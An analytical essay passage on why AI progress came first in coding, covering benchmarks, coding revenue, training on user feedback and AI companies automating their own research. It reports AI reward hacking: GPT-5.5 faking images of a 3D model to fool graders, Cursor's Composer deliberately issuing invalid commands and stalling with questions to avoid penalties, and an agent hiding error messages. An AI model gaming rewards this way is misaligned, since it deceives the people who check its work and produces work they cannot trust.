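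Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported scores of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5 in *AI打工大排行*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives November scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Better models and changes to the testing both contributed to the improvement. For the July round, the testers added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. They also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it cost more to run. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 beat every earlier result with the $50 budget.

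Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months. SWE-bench scores rose from 2% to 49% in about a year, starting two years earlier. Percentages on different tests don't compare well, and changes in method contributed to both increases. Still, AI's lag on Remote Labor Index projects seems to be more in its level of performance than in its rate of improvement. 新智元 reports that the time a project takes a human doesn't predict how hard it is for AI on the index, so a time horizon can't settle the question.

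### Peak scores and dependable work

A model can score well on a test and still be unreliable on long jobs, because small error rates add up. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, independently of the others, completes a 20-step job without an error only 54% of the time. In practice, failures tend to cluster in particular tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A user could rely on the model for the first group, but can't identify those tasks from the average score.

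Tests also tend to be more clearly defined than jobs. A model can earn two thirds of the points on a rubric and still produce work that someone has to redo. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models scored 65% on average against a rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models the following month, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

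*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from test scores with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These differences are almost as large as the gap METR found between software and computer use. So a comparison that measures coding with a tidy test and law with real cases could show a huge difference between the fields even if there were none.

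### Which work the tests cover

In March 2026, Wang and colleagues published a study of how well agent tests match the American labour market, and it shows how uneven the evidence is. They started from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks, and had a language model match test items to kinds of work and to skills. They used 10,288 of the 72,342 items in 43 tests, drawing from each test until more items added no new kinds of work. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

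Test creators have concentrated on computing at the expense of management and law. They have also neglected architecture and engineering, which is 71% digital but has 0.7% of the test items. The items concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and few test dealing with other people, though most jobs involve it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that convenience explains this pattern better than economic value does, but they measure value by payroll (median salary multiplied by the number of workers), not by what customers pay for AI. If businesses buy far more AI for programming than for management, the tests could match commercial demand quite well but payroll badly. They also did not rate each field for convenience, so they inferred the cause from the mismatch rather than testing it. Another possible cause is that computer scientists write most of the tests and know their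 own field best.

The shortage in law is also smaller once employment is taken into account. Legal jobs make up a little under 1% of American employment, so law's 0.3% of test items is perhaps a third of its proportional share. Management has about 7% of jobs and 1.4% of items, or about a fifth of its proportional share. The number of items is also a poor measure of effort. GDPval has only 220 public tasks, but each required an experienced professional, and no other test in the study covers more kinds of work.

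The convenience explanation doesn't fit engineering well. Many engineering calculations have definite answers, and simulators can check a circuit or a beam, yet the field has hardly any test items. The Remote Labor Index supports the explanation better. It was meant to represent the whole freelance market and started with 64 categories of work. It excluded jobs that involve physical labour, dealing with people or a long wait for results. It also excluded back-end programming, because the grading website couldn't display it easily. That left 43 categories, and the finished test covers 23. Convenience clearly limits what researchers test, even when they set out to be broad. It is still unclear whether convenience matters more than commercial demand, and finding out would require independent ratings of both for each field.

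### A fair comparison

A fair comparison starts with a list of occupations chosen before anyone looks at which tests exist. Researchers then collect real assignments from each occupation and time several practitioners on them, recording failures as well as successes. They run old and new models on the same assignments, with the same tools and budget, and repeat each run to see how consistent the results are. Other practitioners judge the work without knowing who produced it. Human judges are expensive, but 新智元 reports that automated graders overrated GPT-5.5's work on the Remote Labor Index almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model.

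If the models do worse on longer assignments, the researchers can report how many times the time horizon doubled per year. Otherwise, they can report how the odds of acceptance changed, along with the starting level, because results on a test that is far too hard or too easy will change little.

The most common error is to assume that AI has made no progress in a field because nobody has tested it there. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that its nine tests mostly leave out the skills they need. Nobody has measured a doubling time for running a hospital ward, so a comparison should list progress in nursing as unknown, not zero. METR also suspects that researchers tend to publish tests in fields where progress is about to come, so existing tests may overstate the progress of AI as a whole. Researchers can fill some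 of the gaps by running older models on new tests, but only while companies still make those models available.

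## Coding revenue and the feedback developers give

Programming is one of the fields where models improved earliest, and the first kind of office work for which AI companies sold billions of dollars' worth of products. If the sales caused the improvement, they should have come first, and there should be some way for the money or the customers to improve the models. The dates are fairly clear, but the revenue figures are patchier, because most come from companies' own announcements and few separate coding from other revenue.

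### Four products and what they earned

Microsoft's code-hosting site GitHub previewed Copilot in June 2021 and began charging $10 a month for it a year later. Copilot used an OpenAI model called Codex to suggest the next few lines while a programmer typed. In July 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that Copilot was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018.

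Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, followed in 2023. Its maker, Anysphere, announced run-rate revenue above $500 million in June 2025 and above $1 billion that November. *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO*, a post that draws on data from the vendor CostHawk, puts Cursor's annual revenue at over $3 billion in 2026. The post describes that figure only as public data, so the figure deserves less trust than the two Anysphere announced.

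Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes, runs and tests code, as a preview in February 2025 and to the general public in May. The company said the product's run-rate revenue passed $500 million by September and reached $1 billion in November. Anthropic (2026) reported over $2.5 billion in February 2026, more than double the level at the start of the year. The later figures that Willison (2026) collected, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, are for the whole company.

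OpenAI reused the name Codex for a coding agent that it launched in May 2025. The figures released since then cover OpenAI as a whole. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% in three months, a person familiar with the matter told The Information for *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The latest annualized figure was about $50 billion, unchanged for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI is promoting Codex to businesses, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that its enterprise business doubled in the third quarter, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). It is unclear how much of that growth came from Codex.

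| Product | First release | Latest revenue for the product alone | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | June 2021 | More than all of GitHub earned in 2018 (July 2024) | Company statement |
| Cursor | 2023 | Over $3 billion a year (2026) | Vendor's post |
| Claude Code | February 2025 | Over $2.5 billion run-rate (February 2026) | Company statement |
| Codex (the agent) | May 2025 | None; only OpenAI's total | Press reports |

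### Run-rate and recorded revenue

A company usually calculates run-rate revenue by multiplying its latest month's revenue by twelve. When a company is growing as quickly as Anthropic, the result is far higher than its revenue over the past year. Anthropic's run-rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its recorded revenue for that year was $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). Its recorded revenue in 2023 was $41 million.

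Anthropic's recorded revenue became public on October 26, 2026, when the company filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing (Anthropic, 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*). Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). A later amendment added the third quarter, when revenue reached $17 billion, compared with $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

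These numbers also suggest that Anthropic's announced company-wide run-rates are accurate. Second-quarter revenue times four is about $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run-rate announced in May. First-quarter revenue was about $4.7 billion, or $19 billion a year, which falls between the February and April run-rates, as expected. The Claude Code figures are probably accurate too, although there is no recorded Claude Code revenue to check them against.

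### How much of the revenue is coding

Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reports revenue of $2.5 billion for Claude Code and $14 billion for the whole company, so the product made up about 18% of the total in February 2026. Its share of growth since the start of the year was larger. Claude Code added at least $1.25 billion of the company's increase of about $5 billion, or at least a quarter.

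Coding's share of revenue was almost certainly higher than Claude Code's, because Anthropic also sells its models to companies that make programming tools, such as Cursor. But people also use Claude Code for other work. In a study of Claude Code sessions over seven months, Anthropic found a shift towards analysing data and writing ordinary documents.

The prospectus doesn't show how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding, because it divides revenue by how customers pay instead of by what they do. According to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an account of the filing on a Chinese financial site, usage charges brought in $13.06 billion in the first half of 2026 and subscriptions $3.22 billion, or about 80% and 20%. Neither percentage is coding's share, since a programmer may pay for Claude Code through a subscription and a law firm may pay by usage.

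Anthropic discloses that business users on its Enterprise plan who don't use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month in the third quarter of 2026, a figure that Rijo (2026) also reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. The top 5% of Claude Code users on the same plan spent about 20 times as much, or up to about $1,500 a month.

This comparison sets the heaviest coders against the average non-coder, so it probably overstates the typical gap. Rojas (2026) gives a better figure in *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*. That average is for large companies and is up from about $6. Using the tool on 20 working days a month would cost about $260 per programmer, roughly three and a half times the $75. The ratio is rough because the two averages come from different groups of customers and different months, but it is probably nearer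 to the typical gap than 20 is.

Some of the gap reflects how coding agents work. Rojas explains that Claude Code charges for every token (a short chunk of text) that the model reads or writes, and that it rereads whole files and histories at every exchange. An hour of an agent's work therefore costs much more than a summary from a chatbot. But customers pay that cost, and by that measure commercial demand for coding is unusually strong.

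Demand for coding agents is especially strong compared with consumer demand. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison points out that ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but only 50 million paying subscribers. He thinks both companies finally found customers willing to pay a lot through agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Lorica adds that other office work may not follow, because companies may commission more software when it becomes cheaper to write, whereas an insurer that processes claims faster has no more claims to process.

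### How sales could improve a model

The simplest way revenue advances AI capabilities is by paying for computers. Sacra, a research firm, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. These figures include the cost of answering customers' requests as well as training new models.

Anthropic's revenue has only recently been enough to cover its spending on compute and infrastructure. Lorica cites prospectus figures showing that the company earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on these in early 2025, so investors had to supply at least 60 cents. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 per dollar. Revenue still doesn't cover what the company has promised to spend. Nolan reports commitments of $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure, or about 13 years of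 revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic can honour them only if sales keep growing or investors keep providing money.

More customers can also leave less compute for research, at least for a while, because a chip that is answering a customer's request can't train the next model at the same time. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but got 80-fold growth, which he gave as the reason for its "difficulties with compute". The 80-fold figure is annualised and corresponds to roughly a tripling in one quarter.

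A company can spend the money it earns from programmers on video, biology or lawyers' rubrics, so coding revenue favours coding only if something influences how the company divides its budget. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic states in its prospectus that it organises its research priorities, product plans and sales teams around business use. This is direct evidence that demand affects priorities, though business use covers more than coding. The filing also lists automating AI development as a goal, which would favour coding even without customers.

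Customers also provide information. When a programmer accepts a suggestion, deletes it, or reports that the program still crashes, the company gets a judgement of the model's work without paying for it. If the tests in the customer's project run afterwards, the results are a second judgement. A developer can collect millions of such reactions, convert them to rewards, and adjust the model's weights to make well-received work more likely, much as it does with the results of a simulated task.

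The choice of reward matters. Suppose a company gives an accepted suggestion +0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If a programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A model trained on this reward learns to make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being useful. With a smaller penalty, the model would interrupt more often. A rejection is also ambiguous, since the programmer may have disliked correct code or just changed plans.

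Large customers can describe failures to the developer in words. By February 2026, more than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic, up from a dozen two years earlier. If a bank complains that a coding agent loses track of dependencies in a very large project, engineers can build a similar project from public code, write tests for it, and train the next model on the result. This takes few examples and no access to the bank's own code, but it depends on employees who understand the complaint. There is very little public evidence of how often this happens.

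### Cursor's training on its own users

Cursor is the clearest example of a company that trains on its customers' reactions. It started doing this with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. Cursor reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. It also says it releases new versions throughout the day and trains on which suggestions people accept and reject.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor extended the method to Composer, its own model for longer programming jobs. Software on users' machines records what they do after Composer responds. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions, converts them to rewards and calculates new weights. It then runs the updated model on its internal tests to check that nothing important has got worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters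 because the method works best when the feedback concerns the version of the model that Cursor is training.

The team compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the new training, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% sooner. Jackson and colleagues give no margin of error. These gains are small but useful for a commercial product, though faster responses are not an improvement in programming ability.

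Composer also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail, because a discarded example carried no penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it never wrote. Without a fix, it would have edited less and less. The engineers fixed both problems by changing the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in training on real users than in a simulation, because real users complain. That is true only if complaints affect the reward, which they hadn't in either of these cases.

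Most of Composer's ability came from sources other than developer feedback. In a description of the first version quoted by Willison, Cursor emphasises reinforcement learning across many development environments and custom systems that could train on thousands of chips. For Composer 2.5, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot had already trained and released. Cursor then continued pretraining it on a large body of code and ran reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its own product, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Composer 2.5 ranked first on one hard set of bug-fixing problems and third on a broader index of coding agents. In its announcement, *Composer 2.5*, Cursor credits larger-scale training, more complex environments and new learning methods.

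Cursor, which perhaps has the best feedback from programmers of any company, still relied mainly on public code, another developer's model and artificial tasks. User feedback seems to have been most valuable for what simulations leave out. Jackson and colleagues say that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and what Cursor adjusted with live feedback, such as when to edit and when to ask, depends on the person. They also consider coding especially well suited to reinforcement learning because a simulated programming environment can be so close to the real one, which is an argument about how easily models can be trained to code.

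A company can also reuse engineering work from a product to train its models. According to AI Engineer, a conference organiser, Cursor built Composer's training system at the same time as its Cloud Agents, which load a user's project onto a remote machine and work there. Training and serving customers both require thousands of such machines, so engineering work for one can reduce the cost of the other. A company that sells legal software has less to reuse, because a contract's quality can't be tested by running it on a remote machine.

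Feedback may also become scarcer as the products improve. Most of Composer's users now respond to an edit within an hour. If agents work alone for several hours, each user will respond less often, though Jackson and colleagues expect each response to be clearer because it will be about a finished piece of work.

### Whose data the companies may use

Contracts largely keep the most valuable customers' data out of training. Terms Anthropic published in 2025 let it train on chats and coding sessions from free and individual paid accounts if the user allows it, but not on what business customers send through its Enterprise plan or API unless they choose to contribute it. OpenAI also doesn't train on business customers' data by default, though it may use individuals' conversations unless they opt out. GitHub doesn't train on data from the business versions of Copilot. Cursor offers a privacy mode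 that keeps a user's code out of training, and employers can require it for all staff.

For Anthropic, this means that most of the revenue comes from customers who mostly don't supply training data. Usage charges, which come mainly from businesses, make up about 80% of revenue, and the other 20% includes business subscriptions. So probably less than a fifth of revenue comes from accounts whose sessions the company could use for training, and only some of those users agree to it. Free users can also agree, but they bring in no revenue.

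These limits apply to training on the customer's text and code, so a company can still hear complaints and study broad patterns of use. Anthropic's study of sessions, for example, found that the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half in seven months. A product manager could use a figure like that to decide what to train the next model on. But someone has to interpret this kind of feedback and build a new training task, so it works more slowly than Cursor's five-hour cycle.

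### Which came first

The first large improvement in coding came before any revenue. In the 2021 paper that introduced the original Codex model, OpenAI reported that Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short Python problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3, its general model from the year before, solved none. GitHub didn't begin charging for Copilot until the summer of 2022.

The next improvement also came mostly before the revenue. Scores on SWE-bench rose from 2% to 49% by October 2024, and changes to the test and the tools account for only part of that rise. Anthropic made the models behind both scores. Its revenue for all of 2023 was $41 million, and Claude Code didn't exist until four months after the second score, so the later billions in revenue and any feedback from Claude Code's users can't have caused the gain.

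This counts against revenue as the first cause. It is weaker evidence against demand, because companies invest in what they expect to sell. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI had almost nothing to sell. By 2024, people at Anthropic could see from Copilot that programmers would pay for help, and investors were covering most of the cost of compute. Testing whether expected sales directed the work would require the companies' budgets and forecasts from 2020 to 2024, which aren't public. Expected revenue fits the dates as an explanation, but without those documents it is very hard to refute.

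Revenue and capability have risen together since 2025, and there is decent evidence that capability increases sales. Lorica notes that models less than six months old produced over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Part of that revenue came from existing customers upgrading, who may spend no more than before. Still, the figure shows that a company that stopped improving its models could not rely on its older ones for much revenue.

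The third quarter of 2026 offers weak evidence that revenue follows model quality. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. The Information reports that OpenAI's sales picked up in the same months with demand for its newer models. But Anthropic also lost about $600 million to lower prices and discounts, Mowshowitz mentions claims of a seasonal dip, and the two companies grew at almost the same rate.

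The reverse effect, in which sales lead to better models, could well have become important by 2026, when revenue began to exceed the compute bill. Timing alone can't isolate this effect, because the companies adopted reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in the same period. A better test would be a company that gained many programmers as customers for reasons other than model quality, such as a distribution deal with a cloud provider. If its models then improved faster than its rivals' at coding but not at other skills, the new customers or their money would be the likely cause.

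## AI companies as their own users: in-house expertise and the aim of automating AI research

AI companies also use their own coding models. Because their researchers and engineers write a lot of software, the companies could favour coding over other skills even if no outside customers paid for it. Their staff can judge a model's code without hiring anyone, and a model that codes well helps them build the next one.

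### Programmers as in-house experts

Claude Code started as an internal tool at Anthropic. Boris Cherny, an engineer there, built a prototype in late 2024 that let Claude work from the command line, and colleagues started using it before the company released a public preview in February 2025. Until that preview, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code, according to *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic post about how far the company has automated its own work.

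AI companies turn a failure into a training task faster when their own engineers encounter it than when an outside customer reports it. Suppose a coding agent stops a program from crashing by hiding the error message. An engineer at the company who reads the change will recognise the trick, can write a test that passes only if the underlying fault is fixed, and may have a new training task the same afternoon.

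Anthropic has used its researchers' sessions with Claude to test how well models choose the next step in research. It found 129 moments in early 2026 when a researcher working on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, took an unhelpful direction. It showed several models the session up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better. It preferred the choices of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

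Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these percentages don't show that the models have better judgement than the researchers. But Anthropic was able to use records of its own staff's work to build a test of research judgement, which is normally hard to score. A company without researchers would have had to pay some to produce such records.

In-house expertise fits each explanation of uneven progress only partly. Like trainability, it increases the capability a company gets for its money, but it comes from whom the company employs rather than from the nature of programming. A company can also buy expertise, as OpenAI did when it recruited physicians to write health rubrics. If a field lags mainly because AI companies lack experts in it, the lag should shrink soon after they hire some. Hiring will help much less if even the experts can't tell a good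 answer from a bad one until years later.

Staff are also unusual users. Much of an AI company's code is recent and concerns machine learning, so its engineers may never notice that a model performs poorly on code such as a bank's forty-year-old payment system.

### What a company lacks for accounting or nursing

An AI company employs only a few accountants, who close the books once a month and don't train models. A programmer checking accounts that a model prepared can confirm that the columns add up, but may not notice that the model counted all the revenue from a three-year contract in the first year. To train a model to do accounting, the company needs accountants who can write realistic ledgers, plant the mistakes that matter and grade the results.

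AI companies have more difficulty improving their models at nursing than at their own work, because they have no hospital wards. A nurse deciding which of six patients to see first relies on how they look and what the night shift mentioned. The result of that decision may appear hours later, in medical records that the companies have no right to see. They can pay nurses to write cases, but these will cover only the difficulties the nurses think of, while using a model in daily work also reveals failures that nobody thought to look for.

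A lack of experts can't be the whole explanation, though. AI companies have plenty of managers who plan projects, set budgets and can judge a model's advice. Yet high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what coding agents write for OpenAI's researchers, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). This may be partly because a plan takes far fewer words than a program. But the models also did badly when METR asked them to design tests of AI. AI companies know that work as well as programming, so the models' weakness at it probably has more to do with how hard it is to train judgement.

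### The stated aim of automating AI research

AI companies also have a strategic reason to favour coding, because better coding models could speed up AI research and, through it, progress in every field. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. A company that expects this has a reason to invest more in coding than revenue from customers alone would justify.

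"Code matters most", Google's co-founder Sergey Brin wrote in a February 2025 note to the researchers who build the company's Gemini models. The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* reprints the note in full. His reason was that he expected artificial general intelligence (AI at about the human level) to arrive when AI improves itself, probably with a great deal of human help at first. Brin also wanted the models to work on Google's own private code, so that its staff could become the world's most efficient programmers and AI scientists. He didn't mention customers in that part of the note.

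In 2026 Brin told Google's AI staff that they "must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution", meaning the ability to carry a long job through to the end (TechRadar, *We must urgently bridge the gap*, based on a report by The Information). Google set up a "strike team" to catch up with Claude, with direct involvement from Brin and Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu. The team's priority appears to be Google's own code. Google couldn't release a model trained on that code, so outside customers would benefit only if the internal tool helped Google build better public models. Claude Code's success may have prompted the effort, but revenue from outside programmers doesn't explain why Google would start with a tool it can't sell.

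In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced the goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By "intern" it means an AI that works under people's direction and can finish clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for several days. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, according to its own measurements.

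Anthropic has put the aim of automating AI research in its stock-market prospectus. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, is the company's core business plan. By his account, Anthropic claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

Anthropic warned investors in an amendment to its prospectus that it had once been slow to notice that its research had sped up a great deal, and that this could happen again. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, quotes the passage. Anthropic added that it might soon reach a threshold in its safety policy for dramatic progress caused by AI. In a further amendment on November 10, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not because of what current ones had done.

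The three companies' statements are good evidence that they aim to automate AI research, but not of how much they spent on it. Even the earliest, Brin's 2025 note, came after the first large gains in coding. The companies may have had the same aim privately before then, but these statements can't show that it produced those gains.

### What OpenAI's researchers get from agents

A company has less reason to keep favouring coding if the models don't speed up its research. Agent use in OpenAI's research organisation has grown quickly. Before June 2026, agents ran for less time than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth.

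The 3.1 figure measures running time rather than output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day and points out that the total includes helper agents and agents running at the same time. An agent that spends six hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that succeeds in six hours. The dollar amounts also measure spending on the agents rather than their results.

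OpenAI also had an automatic classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, including on harder tasks. But a human had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The classifier left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, so the success rates mostly cover work that is relatively easy to check.

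At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. The company cautions that its computing power had also grown, so the agents may explain only part of the increase. Researchers also asked for less human help. They posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with these measures, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and limit the pace.

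### Anthropic's internal measures

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged (accepted into its shared codebase). The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's prospectus reports that Claude's share was above 90% in September and that the increase in code per engineer was more than 45-fold in the third quarter.

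Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. If the two figures are comparable, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, and it is hard to believe that productivity rose as much.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how much faster research would be if the eightfold increase were real. The simplest version of his calculation, in a note that METR (2026) published in July, is:

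research speed-up = M^β

M is the factor by which code output increases, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, research goes 2.83 times as fast. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. One reader objected that easier coding might only let a team try more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Kwa acknowledges that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

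Anthropic has also surveyed its staff. In March 2026, the median estimate from 130 people in its research teams was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The AI safety group Redwood Research was more sceptical, and its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes that an outside party run such surveys. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, because of its sample size and framing and because people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

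However, errors in measuring productivity can go in either direction. METR (2026) concluded that its own study of software developers probably underestimated the benefit of AI, because it lacked the tasks that developers expected AI to help with most.

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

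The test is close to ideal for a machine because the goal is fixed and every attempt is timed. It is also unclear how much room for improvement the original code left. Engineers have already spent years speeding up the code that trains commercial models, so a fiftyfold gain there is very unlikely. AI agents had done less in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) found that four records set between late 2025 and early 2026 were credited jointly to an AI agent and a person, and described the agents' contributions as relatively shallow.

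In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest expected result was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the highest was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The method also didn't work as well on full-scale models.

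### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence from outside the companies is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

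The estimate draws on an Anthropic index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). With models from all developers included, the figure drops to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

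METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that the cause isn't faster growth in training compute, though it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the models couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training.

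Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the models for free. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

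Anthropic had given the public a lower figure in August, saying that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company thought a higher true figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

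A doubling of overall progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and software improvements, so their growth rates add up. If compute grows at rate c and software at rate s, then doubling the total while c stays the same requires software to grow at:

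2(s + c) − c = 2s + c

That is 2 + c/s times the old rate. Software would have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before if compute had been growing half as fast as software, and 3 times as fast if the two had been growing at the same rate. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and AI doesn't provide more of it. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must become 4 to 9 times as fast to make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast. Cotra raises the required speedup to about 10 times because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. This is close to the roughly 12 times that Anthropic's staff report informally, but the result depends heavily on how much labour matters. Making software progress 2.5 times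 as fast would require researchers to be about 6 times as fast under Cotra's assumption, but about 16 times as fast if progress rose only with the cube root of labour.

If METR's estimate is roughly right, the strategy of automating AI research has started to work, and the companies have a stronger reason to keep investing in coding. But that wouldn't show that the strategy is why coding advanced first. Faster research could improve AI equally in every field, leaving coding's lead unchanged. It could also help most in fields with checkable results, because an agent can run through experiments quickly only if something scores them. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it can't show which of these is happening.

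### Why Google fell behind

In 2026 a Google co-founder thought the company was behind in coding, although it seemed to have everything it needed to lead: money, an enormous private codebase and thousands of programmers. The same co-founder had told its AI researchers by February 2025 that code mattered most. Programming is just as easy to check at Google as at Anthropic, so verifiability can't explain the difference between them.

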